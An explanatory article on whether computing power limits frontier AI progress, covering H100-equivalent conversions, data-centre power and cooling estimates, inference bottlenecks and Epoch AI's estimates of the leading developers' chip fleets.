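# Computing power as the limit on frontier AI: H100-equivalents, electricity supply and data centres in orbit

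## What would it mean for computing power to be the binding constraint on AI?

Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity of machines to do arithmetic. AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Finding good values for those numbers takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and so does running the finished system. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier developers, therefore run very large fleets of specialised chips. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI have the largest fleets.

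Many people who follow the industry think the supply of computing power sets the pace of AI progress. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, calls compute "the binding constraint on frontier capability" and wants governments to concentrate on energy permits, chip packaging and memory supply. The term "binding constraint" comes from economics, where it has a fairly exact meaning, but in arguments about AI it tends to cover several claims that need different evidence.

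### What the chips do

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers, with thousands of calculations running at once. The main examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

Engineers count the sums in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP is a quantity, like kilometres. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed, like kilometres per hour. A training run has a size in FLOP; a chip has a speed in FLOP/s. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier training runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 with 26 zeros after it. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in frontier training, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centres. (Epoch AI is a research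 group that tracks the chips, power and money behind AI.)

No chip sustains its peak, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. Suppose it manages 30%, the share in a worked example from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Then

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation).

A single H100 would take more than 5,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while 100,000 of them would take a little under 20 days if their network were fast enough for them to work as one cluster. Since chips differ in speed, analysts usually convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak 8-bit rate.

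### What developers use them for

During training, a model predicts the next fragment of a text, and software compares the prediction with what actually came next and slightly adjusts the model's parameters. This cycle repeats across a large share of the text on the internet. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Ostrovsky puts one chatbot response at roughly 10¹⁴ operations, so a training run takes as much arithmetic as a trillion responses. OpenAI's users, who number around a billion, would reach that total with a thousand responses each. Software agents, which work through long tasks, need far more operations per request.

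The third use, experiments, gets less attention than it deserves. Before committing to a big run, researchers test ideas at smaller scale, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The sample is only three companies, the error bars are wide and the figures measure dollars rather than operations, but in all three cases final runs took less than a quarter of the spending. A developer that runs short of chips can protect both its flagship training run and its service to customers for a while by cutting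 experiments, but it would make fewer discoveries as a result.

### Why more arithmetic has given better models

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that the performance of language models follows a power law in model size, quantity of data and computing power. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C⁻ᵅ

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and C is computing power. L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes, A is a constant, and α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as C grows. In many language-model experiments α is small. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11%, and halving that part takes about a million times the computing power. The curve is a fit to past experiments, and its slope changes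 from one setting to another. It also depends on other ingredients, such as data, growing along with computing power, because a model with too little data for its size gains little from extra parameters.

Small falls in loss have still come with large gains in ability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In their regression, tenfold more training compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. The top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements in method shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase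 in compute.

That is good evidence that most of the progress up to early 2025 came from scale. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if scale stopped growing. Mertens and colleagues estimate compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, which leaves out the computation a model does when it reasons at length before answering. Methods and scale are also hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress in algorithms may depend on growing compute.

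### From money to working chips

A developer needs a chain of suppliers to turn a billion dollars into FLOP/s. A firm such as Nvidia or Google designs the chip, and a fabrication plant, or fab, etches it onto silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC owns the fabs that make most advanced AI chips. Other manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. A packaging plant joins the memory to the processor. Server makers then assemble the chips into larger machines. Nvidia, for example, sells its Blackwell design as a liquid-cooled system of 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. The machines need a building with cooling equipment, a substation, backup generators and either a grid connection or a power plant on site.

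Suppliers along this chain have good reasons to expand more slowly than AI companies would like. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim points out that TSMC faces ruin if it builds a fab and customers don't use most of its capacity. Gas turbine makers, whose business was flat for a decade, are just as wary of orders for several times their usual output.

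Epoch AI estimates the total cost of each gigawatt of computing equipment at about $38 billion: $26 billion for servers and networks, and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry describes a site in Nebraska where an estimated $9.0 billion has bought 237 megawatts of equipment. The site can perform 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to 199,000 H100s. At 30% utilisation, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days.

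### Power and energy

A data centre's size in gigawatts can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the most that the computing equipment can draw at once. Facility power also includes cooling, losses in power supplies, lighting and other uses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. It is ordinarily calculated from energy use over a period such as a year. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025, while the average for data centres of 30 megawatts or more is 1.44. Peak PUE compares maximum capacities and is usually somewhat higher, because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. A "one-gigawatt data centre" may therefore need anything from 1 to 1.4 gigawatts of supply, depending on its peak PUE and whether the figure refers to IT power or facility power.

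AI chips draw about two-fifths of a data centre's total power at peak. On Epoch AI's standard factors, each watt used by an AI chip comes with about 0.74 watts for the processors, memory, networking and other IT equipment around it. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the building adds a further 0.7 watts.

A gigawatt is a rate of electricity use, and a gigawatt-hour is an amount. A site that draws 1 gigawatt all day uses 24 gigawatt-hours, about as much as 830,000 American households using the average of 29 kilowatt-hours a day each. The distinction matters because a grid can have ample energy over a year and still lack the capacity to serve one more large customer on a hot afternoon. Training clusters are hard to supply because, as Uptime Institute's *Capacity allocation and the next generation of AI-era KPIs* (2026) notes, they often run near their peak draw for long periods.

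### When a constraint binds

In *Growth Diagnostics* (2005), the economists Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco advised developing countries to look for the obstacle whose removal would do most for growth, instead of working through long lists of reforms. In their model, each obstacle has a multiplier, λ, equal to the direct gain from easing it slightly, which is zero if the obstacle does not bind. The most conspicuous problem may not have the largest λ. For example, high taxes on foreign borrowing may hardly matter in a country where nobody wants to invest. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, insist that an input can only be judged a binding constraint relative to the other inputs.

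In this invented example, AI chips are useless without electricity, the supply of chips doubles every year, and the electricity available for them grows by 40% a year. The figures are in millions of chips.

| Year | Chips on hand | Chips the electricity could run | Chips running | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 2.0× |
| 2 | 40 | 31 | 31 | 1.6× |
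| 3 | 80 | 44 | 44 | 1.4× |

In year 0, more electricity would not enlarge the working fleet, while another million chips would add a million to it. By year 3, 36 million chips are idle, so only more electricity would enlarge the fleet, which grows at exactly the pace of the electricity supply. The slowest-growing input limits output only once its initial surplus is used up. A Stanford course page's description of a chain whose usable output grows only as fast as its weakest link therefore holds in the long run, but comparing growth rates alone can misidentify the bottleneck for years.

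Real inputs are also less rigid than those in the table. A company short of electricity can buy chips that do more arithmetic per watt, and one short of chips can run smaller models. Several constraints may therefore each limit AI somewhat at the same time.

The question also arises at two levels. The first is whether chips, memory, buildings or electricity limits the supply of computing power. The second is whether computing power limits AI progress more than data, researchers, good ideas or money do. Evidence on one level does not settle the other. A severe shortage of gas turbines, for instance, would be weak evidence about what limits AI progress if researchers had run out of things worth testing.

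### Limits, delays and prices

"We are running out of power" can mean that no more is available on any terms, that more will take three years, or that more will cost extra. Only the first is a hard limit, and hard limits are rare. The largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of around 7 gigawatts, and Ostrovsky notes that a frontier training run could need 10 by the end of the decade. A developer could get past the limit of a single plant by linking several data centres by optical fibre and training across all of them.

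More often, the constraint causes delay. Epoch AI estimates that the time from decision to use is about half a year for a purchase of tens of thousands of GPUs, one to two years for a data centre and four to five years for a new cutting-edge fab. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the lead time. Developers can sometimes move faster, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days.

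In the short run, a higher price mostly determines who gets the existing chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor. The deal eased Anthropic's shortage but didn't increase the world's supply of chips. High prices can increase that supply, but only after the lead times have passed.

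### Three separate claims

One claim is that developers are short of computing power now. Anthropic told prospective investors that a shortage of compute, rather than of customers, limits its business (Observer, *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market*, 2026). Anthropic has a motive to say this, because it is about to sell shares and strong demand attracts investors. But several frontier developers also told Albergotti that they feared they had bought too little compute (*The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, 2026). Heim points out that AI companies have so far preferred to ration subscribers' usage rather than raise prices, so part of the shortage results from the prices they chose.

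A different claim is that supply cannot keep growing at its present rate. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 while OpenAI's quadrupled. OpenAI can keep growing faster than the world total only as long as its share can rise. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth would require investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Even if spending stayed flat, computing power would still grow, because developers would add new and better chips each year.

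The most consequential claim is that a shortage of computing power would delay AI progress. Mertens and colleagues think that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute grows more slowly, because it would have to rely more on better methods. The size of the slowdown would depend on how well those methods can substitute for more compute, and on whether developers cut compute for research or for customers. When Anthropic tightened its usage limits in March 2026, the shortage affected its customers, but nobody outside the company could tell from the limits whether its research had slowed.

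## What is an H100-equivalent, and when does it mislead?

To judge how short of computing power a developer is, analysts first count what it has in H100-equivalents, or H100e, because chips differ in speed. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system performs almost four times as many operations per second as Amazon's Trainium2, but a plain count of chips would treat them as equal. The H100 went on sale in 2022 and became the standard chip for frontier training.

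### The formula

Epoch AI converts chips as follows:

H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

A chip's H100-equivalent (H100e) is its peak rate divided by the H100's, so one H100 counts as 1. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak rate of 1.299 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so it counts as 0.66 H100e.

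"8-bit" refers to precision, which is the number of binary digits, or bits, a computer uses to store each number. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 values, eight bits allow 256 and four bits allow 16. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic less exact, but each time the number of bits halves, a chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second and has less data to move. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers. For chips without an 8-bit mode, it uses the 16-bit rate.

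Inference is more likely to use 4-bit arithmetic, for which the conversion to H100e can already be misleading. Epoch AI counts the GB200 and the GB300, two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as about 2.5 H100e each, but the GB300 is 50% faster at 4-bit arithmetic. A rack of 72 GB300s can perform 1,080 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second, against 720 × 10¹⁵ for a rack of GB200s, according to the specifications in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

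"Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia's GPUs also have a sparse mode. If two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, the hardware skips the zeros and finishes in half the time. Frontier training runs mostly don't use this mode, but Nvidia's data sheets normally give the sparse rate. The H100's data sheet lists 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which Epoch AI halves to get the number in its formula. This step is easy to miss. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives Nvidia's B200 a rate of roughly 10 × 10¹⁵ dense 8-bit operations per second, about twice what Epoch AI's conversion implies. That figure is roughly the chip's 8-bit rate with sparsity, or its dense rate at 4 bits.

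Product names also cause confusion. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, and a GB200 NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources that mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs, or about 127,000 H100e. Counting them as superchips would double that figure. From here on, "a GB200" means one GPU.

### From electricity to chips

Developers rarely publish how many chips they use, but some disclose the power capacity of their data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from that capacity. An H100 server with eight GPUs draws 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU. Network switches and other IT equipment add about 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts of IT power per GPU. The same calculation for a GB200 gives 2,090 watts. One megawatt of IT power can therefore run 688 H100s,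 which count as 688 H100e, or 478 GB200s, which count as 1,210 H100e.

| Chip | Peak dense 8-bit rate (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | H100e per chip | IT power per chip (watts) | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.98 | 1.00 | 1,453 | 690 |
| Trainium2 | 1.30 | 0.66 | 871 | 750 |
| GB200 | 5.0 | 2.53 | 2,090 | 1,210 |
| TPUv7 | about 4.6 | about 2.3 | – | – |

OpenAI says its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. With 1.9 gigawatts, it would have had 1.3 million H100e if all its chips were H100s and 2.3 million if they were all GB200s, so an estimate based on power capacity depends heavily on the mix of chips.

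Epoch AI inferred the mix from Nvidia's sales. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so the chips it added in 2025 probably resemble what Nvidia was selling around then, while the older ones stayed in the fleet. The sales figures have to be weighted by power. If Nvidia sold a million H100s at 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s at 1,000 watts each, the H100s would take 60% of the power, so Epoch AI would assign 60% of the megawatts OpenAI added to H100s and the rest to A100s. It also allows for a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between a chip's sale and its use. A longer delay means fewer Blackwells in the fleet at the end of 2025, and so fewer H100e per megawatt.

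The power figure is uncertain because it could refer to IT power or to facility power. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability to IT power, partly because technology companies usually quote IT power and partly because the facility reading would give a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e. The second reason is slightly circular, since it uses an expectation about the total to interpret the figure from which the total is calculated. Epoch AI then ran the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain quantity from a plausible range. The median was 1.74 million H100e, and 90% of the results fell between 1.25 and 2.19 million.

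OpenAI's spending provides a check that does not depend on how one interprets the gigawatts. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. From those totals, Epoch AI estimated the rate of spending at the end of 2025, divided it by the hourly rental price of one H100e, and got 1.64 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The price assumption looks reasonable. At $1.45 an hour, near the middle of the rental prices Epoch AI cites for August 2025, that many H100e would cost about $21 billion a year. OpenAI spent less than that over 2025 as a whole, as one would expect if its fleet was growing fast.

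The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate based on power is 384,000 H100e and the estimate based on spending is 506,000. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate, which needs fewer assumptions. Both estimates probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them might raise the total by up to a quarter.

On the power-based estimates, OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled during 2025 while its H100e grew about 4.5 times, because the newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Comparing companies by gigawatts can also mislead, because their chips differ in arithmetic per watt. When Epoch AI raised the assumed share of Anthropic's power used by Trainium2 chips from 20% to 80%, its estimate of Anthropic's H100e fell by 15%.

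### Measuring a data centre from outside

Much of the evidence about an individual site is visible from above. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI looks for this equipment along with rows of diesel generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses don't have. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. Counting the cooling fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

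Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that it could predict a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space and the number and size of its fans. The site's IT power then follows:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Multiplying the result by the peak PUE gives the facility power.

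One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From the images, the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document states the capacity in a different form, as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, and a cooling-tower ton is 4,396 watts:

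144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which is closer than one can usually expect from this method. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not found errors that large in practice. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those reference values, so the model is probably less accurate on new sites than this range suggests. Its broader estimate is that IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so a site listed at 100 megawatts would most likely have between 71 and 140.

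Mistaking one kind of cooler for another can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first applied its model for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although one building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

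Permits fill some of these gaps. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the power of each. Operators have often installed enough generators to power the whole site, so total generator capacity was a fair guide to peak power. This is less and less true at the largest AI sites. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI compared six values for the facility power of each building, some from direct reports and some from its own models. The values ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

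Analysts still have to convert the power estimate into a quantity of chips. If nobody has disclosed which chips a building contains, Epoch AI assumes that the owner installed the kinds it was buying one quarter earlier. Confusing H100s with GB200s would change the result by a factor of about 1.8, more than the typical error in the power estimate. Epoch AI also misses some sites, and estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

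### Compute-bound and memory-bound work

Even an exact count of H100e measures only how fast the chips could do arithmetic, and a chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. If the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, the work is compute-bound, and a chip with faster arithmetic will finish sooner. If the fetching takes longer, the work is memory-bound, and the arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

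Inference involves both. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes all the tokens of a request in parallel and stores intermediate results for each in a part of memory called the KV cache. In the second stage, called decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to read both the model's parameters and the KV cache from memory.

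Epoch AI worked out the times for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200s. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so reading all the parameters once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. If 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000 in return, Epoch AI's formulas give:

| Stage | Time needed for arithmetic | Time needed for memory |
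|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 100 milliseconds | about 1 millisecond |
| Decode | at most 50 milliseconds | about 918 milliseconds |

During decode, a chip's arithmetic units are in use about a twentieth of the time. Doubling the chip's FLOP/s would double its H100e but barely speed up decode, while doubling its memory bandwidth would nearly halve the decode time.

Operators have several ways to use the idle arithmetic units. They serve users in large batches, so that the chips read the parameters once for the whole batch. They also start the prefill of one batch while another is decoding. Epoch AI calculates that with both techniques the rack becomes compute-bound at about 870 simultaneous users. For requests of 25,000 tokens the threshold drops to 130, because in this model the arithmetic grows faster than the memory traffic as the text gets longer. Operators can also use a small "draft" model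 to predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in a single pass. This can triple decode speed at a given batch size.

Cloudflare, which runs large open models for its customers, handles the two stages on separate servers. Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov explain in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* that engineers can then tune each group of servers for its stage and even use different hardware for each. All these methods are software and operating choices, so two companies with identical chips may face different bottlenecks.

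Training resembles prefill more than decode, since the model processes many tokens in parallel. Peak arithmetic speed is therefore a better guide to training than to inference, and Epoch AI designed its formula with training in mind. Recent uses of AI depend more on memory. Reasoning models write long passages of intermediate text before they answer, all of it in decode. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for an inference chip with more memory bandwidth, attributes lower utilisation and higher energy use per request to this kind of work. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, points out that agents' long conversations also fill the memory beside the chip with cached data. Operators then have to move some of that data to slower storage and fetch it back efficiently.

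### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a second measure, the Inference Performance Index, for this kind of work. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s. The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian news report on Epoch AI's results, describes the index's workload, in which the model already has 262,000 tokens of context in its cache and processes about 1,000 new tokens for each request. A coding agent reading another error message late in a long task would be in roughly that position.

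The results are far from what H100e would suggest. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on this workload and eight times that of an H200. Its 8-bit rate is only 2.5 times that of an H100. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, and it counts as exactly 1 H100e. The two capacity ratios imply that better memory alone roughly triples an H100's capacity on this workload.

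The difference carries over to the world's stock of chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combines the index with data on chip sales and finds that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. The 90% interval for growth in inference capacity is 4.2 to 5.1 times, but it covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each kind makers had shipped. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half of the peak computing power by mid-2026 but 73% of the inference capacity. Anyone who used H100e to estimate how many agents the world's chips could serve would have missed much of the year's growth.

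The index describes what the hardware could do in principle. When Epoch AI compared it with the measured performance of a newer model, Kimi K3, on GB300s, the real throughput was about half the modelled figure. The size of this error probably differs between chips, because the index leaves out the quality of the software, which varies from one chip maker to another. The index is therefore likely to be more reliable for comparing two generations of Nvidia chips, whose errors are probably similar, than for comparing Nvidia's chips with Google's or Amazon's.

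A benchmark based on real measurements also shows a large gain for the newer chips. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can run per megawatt while meeting set speed targets. Nvidia reports that racks of GB300s ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s. Measured in H100e per megawatt, the advantage is only about 1.7 times. The index's eightfold gain per chip is about fivefold per megawatt, because a GB300 draws more power.

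Nvidia sells these chips, and its "up to 20" applies to one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at one speed target, so 20 is a poor general exchange rate. But the benchmark's requests averaged about 27,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of the context in Epoch AI's workload, so the large gains don't depend on extremely long contexts.

Inference capacity's lead may not keep growing this quickly. Epoch AI expects growth in inference capacity to slow, partly because the move from the H200 to the GB300 was unusually large. The next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, should multiply capacity per GPU by about 2.2.

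### The same chips, different amounts of work

Epoch AI fitted its inference model to 111 real runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia GPUs and found that the GPUs reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed in compute-bound work and about 30% of their peak memory speed. The memory figure is low partly because it includes the time that chips spend passing data to one another. Correcting for both figures and allowing for other delays lowered the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

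Output also depends on how long users are willing to wait. In a test that Nexithon Technologies describes, a rack of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips produced about 48,900 tokens per second while handling 1,536 requests at once. Each user got 32 tokens per second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, the same type of rack gave each user 161 tokens per second but produced only about 800 in total. Total output differed by a factor of about 60, although the H100e was the same in both cases.

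Cheaper equipment around the chips can also make a large difference to their output. WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius ran coding agents on one server with eight B300 GPUs for eight hours at a time. When the server could keep cached context on shared solid-state drives, it produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour as when it relied on the GPUs' own memory. Without the drives, 60% of the prefill work repeated calculations the system had already done. WEKA has an interest in the result, and the test was designed to strain memory, with 512 sessions active at once. But avoiding repeated calculations is a simple mechanism, and it fits what SemiAnalysis reports about agents.

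The network between chips affects how much work they can do together. Epoch AI's index gives a GB300 in a rack of 72 about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a server of eight, though both use the same generation of silicon. In a large training run, thousands of chips must combine their adjustments to the model at every step, so developers build training clusters with fast internal networks. Chips outside the cluster count towards a company's H100e total without contributing to the run.

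Meta, for example, built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 to train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that this was only about 15% of the company's AI computing power at the time. Meta used much of the rest to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. Training its earlier model, Llama 3 405B, had needed 16,000 H100s.

A company's total can also include chips that are not yet running or that somebody else uses. Epoch AI estimates that about 69% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were in operation, since installation takes time, and Google rents out many of those. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, own very little of the computing power they use. The name of a site's owner may not reveal who uses the site, and there may be more than one customer.

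The chips counted in a national total are even more scattered, because they belong to many companies. ChinaTalk puts China's stock at roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e, which is more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by connecting four or ten times as many. ChinaTalk replies that China cannot make enough AI chips for this, and that its competing companies would have to pool their computing power more than any American developer has.

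H100e is still a useful unit for questions about training, because a fleet's H100e total sets an upper limit on the arithmetic it can do. At 30% utilisation, OpenAI's fleet of 1.74 million H100e would perform 10²⁶ operations, the size of a recent frontier training run, in about 27 hours. OpenAI could not have used the whole fleet for one run, since the chips were in many places and a large share served customers. But a run of that size, spread over 90 days, would have needed little more than 1% of the fleet. An error of 30% in the H100e estimate would barely affect that conclusion.

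## How much computing power do the leading AI developers have?

OpenAI probably had the largest fleet of any frontier developer at the end of 2025, with 1.74 million H100e, though Google DeepMind may have had more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the newest figures that cover all five leading developers, and they are for December 2025. Each developer's fleet at least tripled during 2025, so most of the numbers below are probably far lower than the current totals.

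| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
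| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 0.59–0.79 million | SpaceX's own chip counts |

The 2024 figures and the SpaceXAI row come from Epoch AI's fuller documentation. The launch article gave a slightly lower figure for SpaceXAI, 615,000. The estimates for Google and Meta cover only the divisions that build frontier models and the chips that run those models for users.

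### Disclosure and inference

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest estimate interval because its parent, SpaceX, is a listed company that publishes chip counts. At the end of 2025 it had 230,000 GPUs in its Colossus 1 data centre and at least 110,000 in Colossus 2, both near Memphis, for a total of about 554,000 H100e. The main uncertainties are how much computing power it rented elsewhere and whether a second batch of 110,000 GPUs was already running. Epoch AI estimates a one-in-three chance that any of that batch was.

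OpenAI disclosed its power capacity but not its chips, and the evidence for Anthropic is weaker. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI has an interest in making a rival look small, Epoch AI allowed for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo implies that it had about 74% as much power. Late growth could explain much of the gap, since chips that arrive late in a year add little to that year's spending. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, grew from zero in May 2025 to about 470,000 H100e in December, according to Epoch AI's site records. That campus and a second Amazon site in Mississippi probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, not counting the Nvidia and Google chips it rented.

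The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on how each parent company divides its chips. Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation, and its chief financial officer said that around half of its machine-learning capacity served Google Cloud. That half includes businesses' use of DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

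0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

The 35% and the 57% are both guesses, though some evidence supports a large allocation. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that consists mostly of shared AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e in operation. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of that to Meta's AI lab, an assumption it calls "pretty rough" and bases partly on analysts' remarks on a podcast. The ranking of these two labs is therefore uncertain, but Anthropic almost certainly had less computing power than OpenAI.

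Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals also differ slightly in what they count. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models from their own data centres. Anthropic's total includes this computing power because Anthropic pays for it. OpenAI's total probably excludes the equivalent capacity at Microsoft, which OpenAI did not pay for.

### Who owns the chips

According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use, much of it from these five. A ranking by ownership therefore looks quite different from a ranking by use, and adding owned and used capacity together would count many chips twice.

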